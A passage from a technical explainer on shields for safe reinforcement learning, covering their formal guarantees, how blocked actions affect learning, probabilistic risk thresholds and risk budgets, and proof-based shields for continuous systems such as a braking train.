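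The second property is *minimum interference*, which means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, taking that action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does later. To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct such an environment by giving equal probability to all continuations that the model permits. After a blocked action, the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps. Each of those steps has positive probability in the constructed environment, so the whole sequence does too.

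Neither proof depends on the learning algorithm. The shield restricts which actions the environment can receive, so the guarantee holds for an untrained agent that picks commands at random as well as for a trained one. The proofs don't cover how this restriction affects learning, which Alshiekh and colleagues studied in experiments on the same examples.

Minimum interference is also a weaker requirement than its name suggests, because it is defined relative to the model. The shield that allows the aircraft only to hold meets this requirement, since every turn could end on the grass in the adversary's version. If the real steering never fails, that shield forbids dozens of harmless commands but still counts as minimally interfering. A designer who finds a shield too strict has to improve the model, because the shield already allows every command that is safe in the model.

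### Where the true state enters

The third condition, which is the formal version of the state assumption, is easy to miss because it appears in the proof only as notation. The correctness claim is about the labels f(s₀), f(s₁), …, and the shield receives the same labels as input. The observer function may discard information, for instance by reporting only that the tank is neither nearly empty nor nearly full. But because it is a function of the true state, it always gives the same label for the same state, and the definition does not allow for noise, delay or error.

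If a camera supplies the labels, the shield receives an estimate of f(s) instead of the true value, and the proof no longer applies to the run. The effect of a wrong label depends on how engineers implement the shield. On the taxiway, the label can be the complete state, and Alshiekh and colleagues show that the shield then reduces to a table without memory. A wrong label makes such a shield use the wrong row for that step.

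A single sensor error can switch off a shield with memory. Suppose that the steering is reliable and an aircraft at (4, 0) holds its course. The model then permits only (4, 0) as the next label. If the camera reports (3, 0) for a single frame, the game moves to the paradise state, because the environment seems to have broken the model. Every action in the paradise state counts as winning, so the shield, if engineers implement it exactly as defined, allows every action from then on. This rule makes sense when the labels are exact, because an impossible label then proves that the model is wrong and the guarantee has already lapsed.

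The 2017 experiments could not reveal such problems. In the car example, the program uses the car's exact position and heading to calculate which side of the car is less than 60 pixels from a wall, and the shield receives the result as input. In the test on the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steered a submarine using only images of the screen, but the shield's inputs, including the submarine's depth, its oxygen supply and the number of divers on board, came from the simulator's internal state.

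In present-day software such as Pranger and Könighofer's library, the programmer codes the same step as a translation function τ, which turns each observation into a state of the shield's model. In the simplest case, τ copies the agent's coordinates, and with a coarser model it also rounds continuous values. The programmer doesn't need to write τ for the library's own grid worlds, because the software generates the model from the environment and the two match by construction. Unlike f, τ starts from what the agent observes and not from the true state. For an aircraft with a camera, τ would have to include the neural network that estimates position and heading, and the 2017 proof would apply only if that network never made a mistake.

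## How does a shield change what the agent learns?

A shield with an absolute guarantee protects an untrained agent as well as a trained one, but it changes the experience the agent learns from. The agent never observes what a blocked action would have done, and under a post-shield it observes the results of actions it did not choose. Engineers therefore have to decide how the learning algorithm should treat blocked and replaced actions.

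### Masking forbidden actions

With a pre-shield, the usual method is action masking. Many learned policies give each action a probability. Masking sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. At (1, 0) on the taxiway, the shield for the exact version forbids left. If the agent's policy gives left a probability of 0.5, hold 0.3 and right 0.2, the masked policy chooses hold with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4.

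Q-learning, another common method, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each state and action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts optimally afterwards. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm shifts Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes the maximum over only the actions a′ that the shield allows in s′. To see why, suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and all values start at 0. The agent can never use left at (1, 0), so the value of left stays at 0 while the values of hold and right fall below zero. A maximum over all three commands would pick left, and the agent would overrate (1, 0).

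### Replacing an action and assigning the reward

A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but the rule for replacing unsafe actions affects what the agent explores. If the replacement is always the same emergency action, the agent gathers a lot of experience of that action. Projection, which picks the closest safe action, concentrates exploration at the edge of the safe set, for instance at the sharpest steering angle the shield allows. Choosing a random safe action spreads exploration evenly but makes less use of what the agent has already learned. Pranger and Könighofer suggest the safe action with the highest Q-value, which stays closest to the agent's value estimates.

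Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If the agent ranks right first and hold second at (4, +1), the shield rejects both and executes left. The agent can then update its values for all three actions after one step.

The next question is which action should get the reward. Suppose the agent chooses hold at (4, +1), the shield executes left, and the environment returns the reward r. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes four schemes, where p is a penalty:

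| Scheme | Reward recorded for hold (chosen) | Reward recorded for left (executed) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | r | – |
| Penalty | r − p | – |
| Safe action | – | r |
| Both | r − p | r |

Alshiekh and colleagues always give the reward r to the executed action, and give the rejected action either a punishment or the same reward. If both actions get r, hold and left look equally good at (4, +1), so the final policy may well choose hold, which is harmless as long as the shield stays in place.

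The literature gives conflicting advice on which action to credit with the reward. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the executed action, because otherwise the agent associates rewards with the wrong actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested the schemes on a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but lowered performance with replacement. The effect was especially clear for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, which assumes that its current policy chose the actions in its training data. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning do not need this assumption. The penalty scheme gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions.

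But penalties did not help everywhere. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only agent that found the optimal path submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties. The best scheme seems to depend on the algorithm and the task, so designers have to find it by testing.

### Convergence with a fixed shield

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on any MDP, given enough exploration. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs carry over to an agent with a fixed shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. Each of its states is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and a shield state. A pre-shield removes the forbidden actions from each pair. A post-shield keeps them but changes their effect. If c(s, q, a) is the action that reaches the environment when the agent chooses a, the new transition probabilities are

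P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, c(s, q, a), s′),

where q′ is the shield's next state. For the agent, hold at (4, +1) is then just an action with the same effect as left.

This argument holds under two conditions. First, the agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank, with its three-second rule for the valve, an agent that observes only the water level and the valve's position can't tell when its command will work, so what it observes no longer forms an MDP. If the shield has no memory, as on the taxiway, the environment's state is enough. Second, the rule for replacing actions must stay the same over time. The rule may be random, but its probabilities may depend only on the current state and the agent's choice or ranking of actions.

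The agent converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may not be the best safe policy. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, generally has no convergence proof that could be extended to learning with a shield, so the evidence there comes from experiments.

If the shield changes during training, P′ changes too, and the agent's earlier value estimates are based on the old P′. Suppose engineers tighten the taxiway shield halfway through training to keep the aircraft away from position 5. The agent's value estimates for some states may still include rewards from routes through position 5 that the shield now blocks. Once the shield stops changing, the agent again faces a fixed MDP and can converge if it keeps exploring and updating its values.

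Designers sometimes accept this disruption. In one environment in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), training began with the shield off, and the threshold for unsafe behaviour fell steadily from 0.5 to 0.125. The overview article suggests tightening a shield when the agent's new behaviour approaches unsafe regions and relaxing it as the agent becomes more proficient.

### Learning with and without a shield

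Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five simulated environments. In the two grid worlds, a robot has to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. In the smaller grid world, the robot also must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In the driving task, a car has to drive clockwise around a block, choosing among eight headings. In the water tank task, the agent has to discover how heating costs depend on the water level.

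The overview article also reports two tests with delivery drones. In the first, the shield assumes that a second drone is trying to cause a collision. The second test reuses the windy delivery among buildings, with a shield that blocks actions whose risk of a crash within 20 steps exceeds a threshold of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Pranger and Könighofer use a similar shield, with thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01, for an agent that crosses slippery tiles next to lava.

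| Environment | Algorithm | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues | Q-learning with a table | Top score, but with violations; large penalties prevent the top score | Top score sooner, no violations |
| 15 × 9 grid, same paper | Q-learning with a table | Violations, suboptimal path | No violations; optimal path in one variant |
| Car, same paper | Deep Q-network | Still crashes at the end of training | Learns faster, never crashes |
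| *Seaquest*, same paper | Deep Q-network | Similar score | Similar score, no violations |
| Water tank, same paper | Q-learning and SARSA, a related method | Optimal policy | Optimal policy much sooner |
| Two drones, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | PPO with masking | Eventually avoids collisions | Similar reward in a fraction of the time, no collisions |
| Drone in wind, same article | PPO with masking | Most violations | Faster learning and higher reward at thresholds 0.03 and 0.05 |
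| Slippery tiles, Pranger and Könighofer | PPO, with masking for the shield | Reasonable reward, but violations throughout training | High reward early, few violations |

The results mostly favour shields, and they are good evidence that a correct shield need not slow learning. But they come from small simulations in which the researchers could give the shield a suitable model and the exact state, so they are weak evidence about learning on real machines.

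### Why blocking actions can speed up learning

The speed-up is easiest to explain when rewards are sparse, for instance when the agent is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away and an untrained agent has a 10% chance of a fatal accident at each step. It survives all 20 steps in only about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰), and even then it may miss the goal. The other attempts teach it about accidents but nothing about the goal. With a shield, every attempt can continue to the end, and the agent has fewer actions to try.

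The two-drone test fits this explanation. According to the overview article, avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled it. In *Seaquest*, the shield enforced only two rules about when the submarine should surface. The agent still had to learn to deal with enemies and find divers, which may be why its score did not improve.

Some of the apparent improvement comes from the shield rather than from better learning. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of *Snake*, in which each snake tries to eat all its apples first or cut off its opponent. In their first experiment, the agent trained and tested with a shield won 96 of 100 games, and the unshielded agent won 54. But the agents' only input was the distance to the next apple, so the unshielded agent could hardly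 learn to avoid the other snake, while the shield had access to both snakes' positions.

### Removing the shield after training

In the same *Snake* study, Könighofer and colleagues also tested what agents had learned about safety. They trained deep Q-networks for 270,000 steps, pausing every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without a shield. Some agents trained without a shield, some with an ordinary shield, and some with an "informed" shield, which also gave the agent a penalty of 100 for each blocked action.

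Every kind of shield improved performance during training. But in most experiments, policies trained with a shield were less safe once it was removed than policies trained without one, even when the agents had received penalties for blocked actions. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs it in deployment.

The taxiway example shows how this dependence can arise. At (3, +1), hold is acceptable because the aircraft can still straighten out at (4, +1). At (4, +1), hold is fatal, but the shield blocks it, so the agent never experiences the result. A neural network estimates values for unfamiliar cases from similar ones, so it may rate hold at (4, +1) about as highly as hold at (3, +1). A penalty for each blocked action gives the network some information, but its training data don't include the accident or the moves leading up to it. The overview article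 notes that exploring unsafe states can also help an agent understand its task.

Adding a shield only after training has a different drawback, because the agent may already rely on unsafe actions. The shield's corrections can then disrupt its strategy and reduce its reward more than if it had trained with the shield. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares this approach with using a pre-shield during training, where the agent can learn a near-optimal strategy within the shield's limits. It is therefore safest to use the shield during training and keep it afterwards.

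If engineers want to remove the shield, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes fading it out. The shield acts with a probability that falls over time, so the agent gradually experiences the consequences of actions the shield used to block. This means accepting some violations, which is reasonable in a simulator or where violations are not dangerous.

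### When the shield is too strict

In the windy drone test, the shield with a threshold of 0 forced the drone to fly all the way around a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than the unshielded drone, and earned more reward. The effect was smaller in *Snake*. A shield with a risk limit of 1% kept the snake away from apples whenever there was even a slight danger of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first. Agents with a limit of 50% did slightly better in training.

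An agent can't discover that its shield is too strict, because it never tries the blocked actions. On the taxiway with adversarial steering failures, where the shield allows only hold, learning converges at once and there are no accidents. The reward curve would look stable even if the aircraft were stuck away from the centre line. To find the problem, engineers have to compare the results with those from a looser shield or examine the model behind the shield.

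### The expertise that shielding still requires

Pranger and Könighofer write that shields have seen little use in reinforcement learning research, and they identify two obstacles. The first was the manual work that their tool Tempest required. To use a shield, researchers had to run Tempest from the command line, read its output tables with their own code and connect the result to a learning program. Their Python library, TempestPy, now does this for any environment that uses Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold.

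The second obstacle is the model, which the user has to write in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. The taxiway model would need only two variables and a few rules. For a realistic environment, the user must also decide which details matter for safety and write the translation function τ. Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models "a formidable challenge".

Their second contribution, Minigrid Safe, avoids this step for its own grid worlds by translating them into PRISM automatically, so a user can train a shielded agent without knowing the PRISM language. They plan similar translators for other simulators, including Isaac Lab, which is used in robotics. Such a translator copies the rules of a simulator, so someone would still have to measure how often a real aircraft's steering fails.

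## What can a shield promise when no action is free of risk?

On the taxiway with unreliable steering, a shield with an absolute guarantee allows only the hold action. A probabilistic shield allows actions with a small risk, which gives the agent more freedom. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) set out the version of this idea that later papers extend and criticise. The main criticism is that limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run.

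### Computing the risk of an action

Let Vₕ(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from s, over all the ways the agent could behave. Unsafe states have the value 1 for every h, and all other states have V₀ = 0. A dynamic program computes each horizon from the one before:

Vₕ₊₁(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vₕ(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. With a horizon of H steps, the risk of action a in state s is Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_H(s′). According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computing time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

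In the failing version of the taxiway, with a horizon of five, an aircraft at (1, −1) leaves the pavement on the next step whatever it does, so that state has value 1. At (2, −1) the best command is "right". It fails with probability 0.1, and a failure leaves the aircraft at (1, −1), so the value is 0.1. From (3, −1) an accident takes two failures in a row, so the value is 0.01. All straight states have value 0, because the aircraft can hold its course forever.

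At (3, 0), the command left works with probability 0.9 and leads to (3, −1), whose value is 0.01, so its risk is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

| Position | Lowest risk at heading −1 | Risk of left at heading 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |

The horizon is finite because even a very rare event will eventually happen if the system runs forever. In many systems, every action therefore has an infinite-horizon risk of 1, so the shield could not distinguish safer actions from riskier ones. The overview article suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs. A short horizon also limits how far model errors can accumulate, but the shield then doesn't account for any danger beyond it.

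The word "lowest" in the definition means that the risk of an action assumes the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, which a learning agent may not do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, the preprint of the 2020 paper, considers the opposite assumption, that the agent will make the worst choice at every later step, and warns that the resulting shield may be too restrictive. On the taxiway, that shield would block every action. An agent at (3, 0) that keeps steering left leaves the pavement within five steps with probability 0.99, so even hold would have a worst-case risk of 0.99 there.

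### Relative and absolute thresholds

Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their shield allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s.

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. It always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action to take.

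An absolute threshold λ allows an action if its risk is at most λ, whatever the alternatives are. Scarbro and colleagues use absolute thresholds. They object to relative ones because these always allow the safest action in a state, even when that action is very dangerous, so the shield cannot guarantee much about the run.

The two rules give very different shields on the taxiway:

| State | Lowest risk | Relative, δ = 0.1 | Absolute, λ = 0.05 |
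|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | hold | left, hold, right |
| (2, 0) | 0 | hold | hold, right |
| (3, −1) | 0.01 | left, hold, right | right |
| (2, −1) | 0.1 | left, hold, right | none |

The relative shield forbids a turn with a risk of 0.009 at (3, 0), because the safest command there has zero risk and any multiple of zero is zero. Yet at (2, −1), where the safest command already has a risk of 0.1, it lets an aircraft hold, even though holding is certain to end on the grass. A larger δ would correct the second fault but not the first. Heck and colleagues found the first fault in all their test problems, where some behaviour was free of risk, so the relative shield allowed no risky choice for any δ. They therefore also tested an additive version, which uses the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

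The absolute shield behaves more sensibly at (3, 0) and (2, 0), but it can leave the agent stuck. With λ = 0.05 it allows left at (3, 0) and blocks it at (2, 0) and (1, 0), where the risk of turning left is 0.09 and 0.9. If the agent turns left at (3, 0), the aircraft reaches (3, −1) with probability 0.9, and there the shield allows only right. If that command fails, the aircraft is at (2, −1), where the shield blocks all three commands. Turning left at (3, 0) therefore leaves the agent stuck 9% of the time. The sensible fallback in the stuck state is to command right, the least risky option, which still works 90% of the time.

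### Experiments with Pac-Man and warehouse robots

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* tests the relative shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. The dots affect the score but not safety, so the shield's model leaves them out. In one maze, this reduces the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². Jansen's team observed the ghosts in small mazes to estimate their movement probabilities.

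Even the smaller model is too large to analyse in one piece, so for each decision the program analysed only the states reachable within ten steps. It could treat each decision separately because a relative shield never removes the safest action, so shielding one state doesn't change the lowest achievable risk in another. It also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. This can understate the danger, since the safest escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

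The agent learned for 300 games with a simple form of Q-learning. It gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it.

| Maze, number of ghosts | Time to compute shield | Average score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6, 2 | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
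| 17 × 10, 3 | 1 hour | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25, 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the agent rarely or never won. The preprint attributes these losses to the ten-step horizon, which is too short for the shield to detect that ghosts are closing in from several sides. By the time the danger falls within the horizon, even the safest move may be bad, and a relative shield still allows it.

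In the second test, a forklift had to collect packages without colliding with other forklifts. The shield covered only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The forklift completed 16% of its runs without a shield, 31% with two shielded crossings, and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference, which suggests that engineers can sometimes compute a shield for only a few critical places.

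As in the *Snake* experiment, the comparison favours the shield, because the shield had a full model of the opponents' movements while the agents worked from a few features, such as the distance to the nearest dot.

### Online shielding

Computing a shield before training can take hours, which is a problem when the environment is large or changes often. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, compute it while the agent is running. They use the time between decisions, since many agents don't make one at every step. A robot in a corridor, for instance, has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end.

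While the robot travels, the shield lists the situations the robot might face on arrival, including the possible positions of the other robots. For each situation, it builds a small MDP of the near future and computes the risk of every action. When the robot arrives, the shield looks up the actual situation and blocks the actions that are too risky compared with the safest one.

This avoids analysing situations that never arise, and the separate calculations can run in parallel. Könighofer and colleagues report that the approach was fast enough for the two-player *Snake* game. But the saving depends on the time between decisions. The aircraft on the taxiway receives a command at every step, so its shield would have only one step to prepare for the next decision.

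Online shielding computes the same kind of risk as the earlier method, only later, so it inherits the same weakness over long runs.

### Small risks add up

The overview article illustrates the weakness with an agent that can repeatedly choose between a safe action A and a risky action B. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must be at most 0.1, and a policy that takes B at most once meets this requirement. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on, and it allows B again at the next step for the same reason. The shield therefore lets an agent take B at every step, which violates the requirement.

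Scarbro and colleagues prove how bad this can get for an absolute threshold. If the agent starts in a state where the shield allows some action and never reaches a stuck state, the probability of an accident within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

The proof starts from the fact that an action's risk includes the chance of an accident on the next step, so an allowed action causes an immediate accident with probability at most λ. If there is no accident, the agent is in another state with an allowed action, and the argument repeats. The agent therefore survives n steps with probability at least (1 − λ)ⁿ.

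For λ = 0.05 and n = 30, the bound is 0.79. Lowering it to 0.05 over the same 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.0017. Using a longer horizon in the shield's calculation does not improve the bound. Scarbro and colleagues show this with a two-state example, in which one action has a risk of exactly λ and an agent that keeps choosing it reaches the bound for every n.

Most systems will do better than the worst case. For example, a taxiway agent might weave from side to side under the shield with λ = 0.05, where the fallback in stuck states is the least risky command. Using only allowed commands, it can pass through (3, −1) or (3, +1) about once every three steps. Each pass carries a risk of 0.01, so the total risk after nine passes is about 9%. This is far below the worst case of 79% but almost twice the threshold, even though no allowed command along the way had a risk above 0.01.

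The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because the "no stuck state" condition fails. If the shield allows any turn, enough failures in a row will carry the aircraft to (1, −1) or (5, +1), where every command has a risk of 1. The condition is met only if the shield allows no command except hold. In Scarbro and colleagues' own taxiway model, the shield for perfect perception allowed at least one action in every state.

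There is also no general limit on how often an agent gets stuck. Scarbro and colleagues construct a model in which an allowed action leads to a stuck state with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. This can happen because an action's risk is an average over its outcomes. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the least risky action in some state has a risk of 0.051, so the shield allows no action there. An action that leads to this state 98% of the time, and to a harmless one otherwise, has a risk of just under 0.05, so the shield allows it.

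They suggest that, before deployment, engineers measure how often stuck states occur. Changing the threshold or the horizon may remove them from a particular system.

### Remembering the risk already taken

A permissive policy is a set of allowed choices that keeps the whole run within the limit, whichever of them the agent makes. In the example with A and B, it allows B at the second step only if the agent did not take B at the first. The overview article prefers shields without this memory of earlier choices. It argues that permissive policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of past risks that caused no harm. In the example, an agent that took B and survived may not take B again, although it is in the same position as an agent that took A.

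That objection is reasonable if the aim is to make a good decision now. But a limit on the accident rate over many runs also covers the runs in which B went wrong, so whether the agent meets it depends on what the agent does in every run. Keeping to at most one accident in 20 missions therefore requires the memory.

Heck and colleagues prove that the memory has a drawback. Their argument amounts to this case. A coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door, and the limit on the accident probability is 0.5. An agent that would take the fatal door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room it is, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to have an accident.

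When an agent chooses the fatal door in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. If the shield blocks the door, it interferes with an agent that meets the limit. If it allows the door, it must block the fatal door in the second room, which interferes with the other agent that meets the limit. Such cases exist for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, so no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some safe policy. A shield with an absolute guarantee can do both, because its limit is 0.

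Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their *optimistic shield* keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken. For an agent that doesn't choose at random, each step adds

(probability of the run so far) × (risk of the chosen action − lowest risk available).

On the taxiway, with a risk limit of 0.05 for the whole run, the command left at (3, 0) adds 0.009 to the total. If this command and the command right after it both work, the aircraft reaches (2, 0), and the probability of the run so far is 0.81. Another left would add 0.81 × 0.09, or about 0.073, and take the total over the limit, so the shield blocks it. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

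But the total covers only the run that happened. It omits what the agent would have done after a different sequence of failures, so the true accident probability can exceed the limit. The *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst case for those other runs. This guarantees the limit, but in the experiments the shield was as strict as one with an absolute guarantee.

A third method builds a shield from recorded behaviour. It starts with only the safest actions and adds recorded choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it. After each addition, it computes the highest accident probability the shield would permit and keeps the choice only if that probability is within the limit. The table gives results for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell shows the probability of failure, with the share of choices the shield allowed in brackets.

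| Task, limit | No shield | Absolute guarantee | Additive relative shield | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.050 (85%) |
| Drone delivery, 0.05 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.001 (21%) | 0.050 (26%) |
| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (about 100%) | 0.200 (66%) |

The relative shield tended to block either almost every risky choice or nothing. The shield built from a log used all the permitted risk without exceeding it. It needed up to 500 MB of memory and usually about 40,000 steps of recorded behaviour to come close to its best performance. An online version, which learns during operation, blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. The largest of the four test models had 87,000 states, so these results provide little evidence about very large systems.

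### A guarantee for the whole run

A risk budget is another way to limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the aircraft starts at (3, 0) with a budget of 0.05. Before each command, the agent assigns each possible next state a budget at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from that state. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current budget. An accident state must receive a budget of 1. Since the average never rises, the probability of an accident cannot exceed the initial 0.05.

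After a successful left, the aircraft is at (3, −1) and can still have its full budget of 0.05. The command right fails with probability 0.1 and then leads to (2, −1), where the aircraft needs a budget of 0.1. Allowing for this failure uses 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the current budget. The remaining 0.04, divided by the 0.9 probability of success, gives the aircraft a budget of about 0.044 if the command works. If it fails, the aircraft has just enough budget to try right again. A success then brings it to (1, 0) with no budget left, and from there it may only hold. In the example with the two rooms, the agent would have to divide its budget before the coin toss, and this division would determine in advance which fatal door the shield allows.

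*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a method that aims at a strict guarantee for the whole run, both during training and afterwards. The safety requirement limits the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so an accident at step 300 counts as much as one at step 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would count only about 5% as much. Earlier methods with strict guarantees often relied on linear programming, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider too hard to scale. Their shield instead uses value iteration, a dynamic program like the one above, in a form that also bounds its own approximation error.

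The guarantee requires known safety dynamics, which are the probabilities of all the moves that matter for safety. Some newer methods learn these probabilities from data, for example in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Small errors in the probabilities can greatly change the risk. If the steering on the taxiway fails two times in ten rather than the assumed one, choosing left at (3, 0) has a risk of 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032, more than three times the value in the shield's table.

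## What if there is no exact finite model of the environment?

The shields described so far need a finite list of states and exact rules or probabilities for moving between them. Engineers may lack one or both. A train's position and speed vary continuously, so no finite list covers them, even if the equations of motion are known. In other systems the states are easy to list, but nobody knows how likely each move is. Researchers have relaxed both requirements, while still assuming that the shield has access to the true current state.

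### Dividing a continuous space into cells

The most direct approach divides the continuous space into cells and solves a game on them. To be sound, the model must include every move possible from any point in a cell. Suppose each cell is one metre wide and an aircraft drifts half a metre per step across the pavement. Depending on where it starts in a cell, it either stays in that cell or enters the next one. The game lets the environment choose, so in the worst case the aircraft enters a new cell at every step, twice as fast as it really drifts. The shield remains safe but blocks some harmless commands.

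Smaller cells reduce this error, but many more of them are needed. Dividing each of a robot's six variables into ten intervals gives a million cells, and halving the width of the intervals raises that to 64 million. Online shielding avoids analysing all of them, but Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* that such methods mostly guarantee safety for only a limited number of steps and often give up precision or generality for speed.

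### Proving a formula instead of filling in a table

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many states at once. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a train must stop before a point e on the track. At each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the driver either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A. A train at position x with speed v needs v²/(2B) metres to stop, so it is safe as long as

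x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

The shield always allows braking. It allows accelerating only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

In words, the train must still be able to stop after one more cycle of acceleration. With v = 20 m/s, B = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 2 s, the train needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes at once. If it accelerates for one cycle first, it travels 41 metres, reaches 21 m/s, and then needs another 220.5 metres to stop. The shield therefore forbids acceleration when less than 261.5 metres remain.

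The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which combines program steps with differential equations. Its central formula has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

This means that if the starting condition holds, the system is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller takes an allowed action and the physics then follows the equations. An expert proves the formula with a theorem prover, usually by finding a condition that every round preserves. For the train, that condition is the first inequality above.

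Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), turn such a proof into a shield with two monitors. The *controller monitor* checks whether the proof covers a proposed action. The *model monitor* compares the previous state, the action and the new state, and checks whether the change is consistent with the equations. As long as it is, the agent may take only actions that pass the controller monitor. If it isn't, the agent may take any action, because the proof no longer justifies the restriction.

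Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe, including during training, if the equations describe the environment accurately. They also assume the agent observes the entire state. The model monitor adds a check that the 2017 game-based shields made only through their labels, but it detects a wrong model only after the environment has deviated from the model's predictions.

The method was tested on simulated cruise control, where a car must follow another without crashing or falling too far behind. After 100,000 steps of Q-learning, the learned policies were run from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable.

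| Training | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors removed the crashes, but the agent still followed well from fewer than 4% of the starting states. In a second test, the gap between the cars had a 5% chance of shrinking by two units, which the model did not allow for. The agent trained with monitors then crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for the other agent. This result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover it, and it comes from one simple simulation.

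### Measuring the brakes while the train runs

If engineers don't know how well the brakes work, they have to assume the worst, and the train brakes too early. Feng and colleagues let the shield improve its assumptions during operation. In their extended example, the commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, which together guarantee a braking rate of

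(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the bounds start at 0.6 and 0.1. The guaranteed rate is 0.5 m/s², so a train at 20 m/s must keep 400 metres free. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, 235 metres are enough.

Two measurements with different commands are enough to estimate θ, because subtracting one from the other cancels φ. The measurements contain random noise, so the method combines many of them into a bound that holds with high probability. This requires the noise to be normally distributed with known variance. The shield's rules must also be written so that a tighter bound can only make the shield more permissive. A new measurement therefore can't cause a state that counted as safe to be reclassified as unsafe.

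Feng and colleagues also handle an unknown that varies along the track, such as its slope. The expert supplies a limit on how quickly the slope's effect changes from one metre to the next, so a measurement at one point bounds the effect at nearby points. The final guarantee covers both the control rule and the statistics, but an expert has to write the model, specify the form of the unknowns and write the proof.

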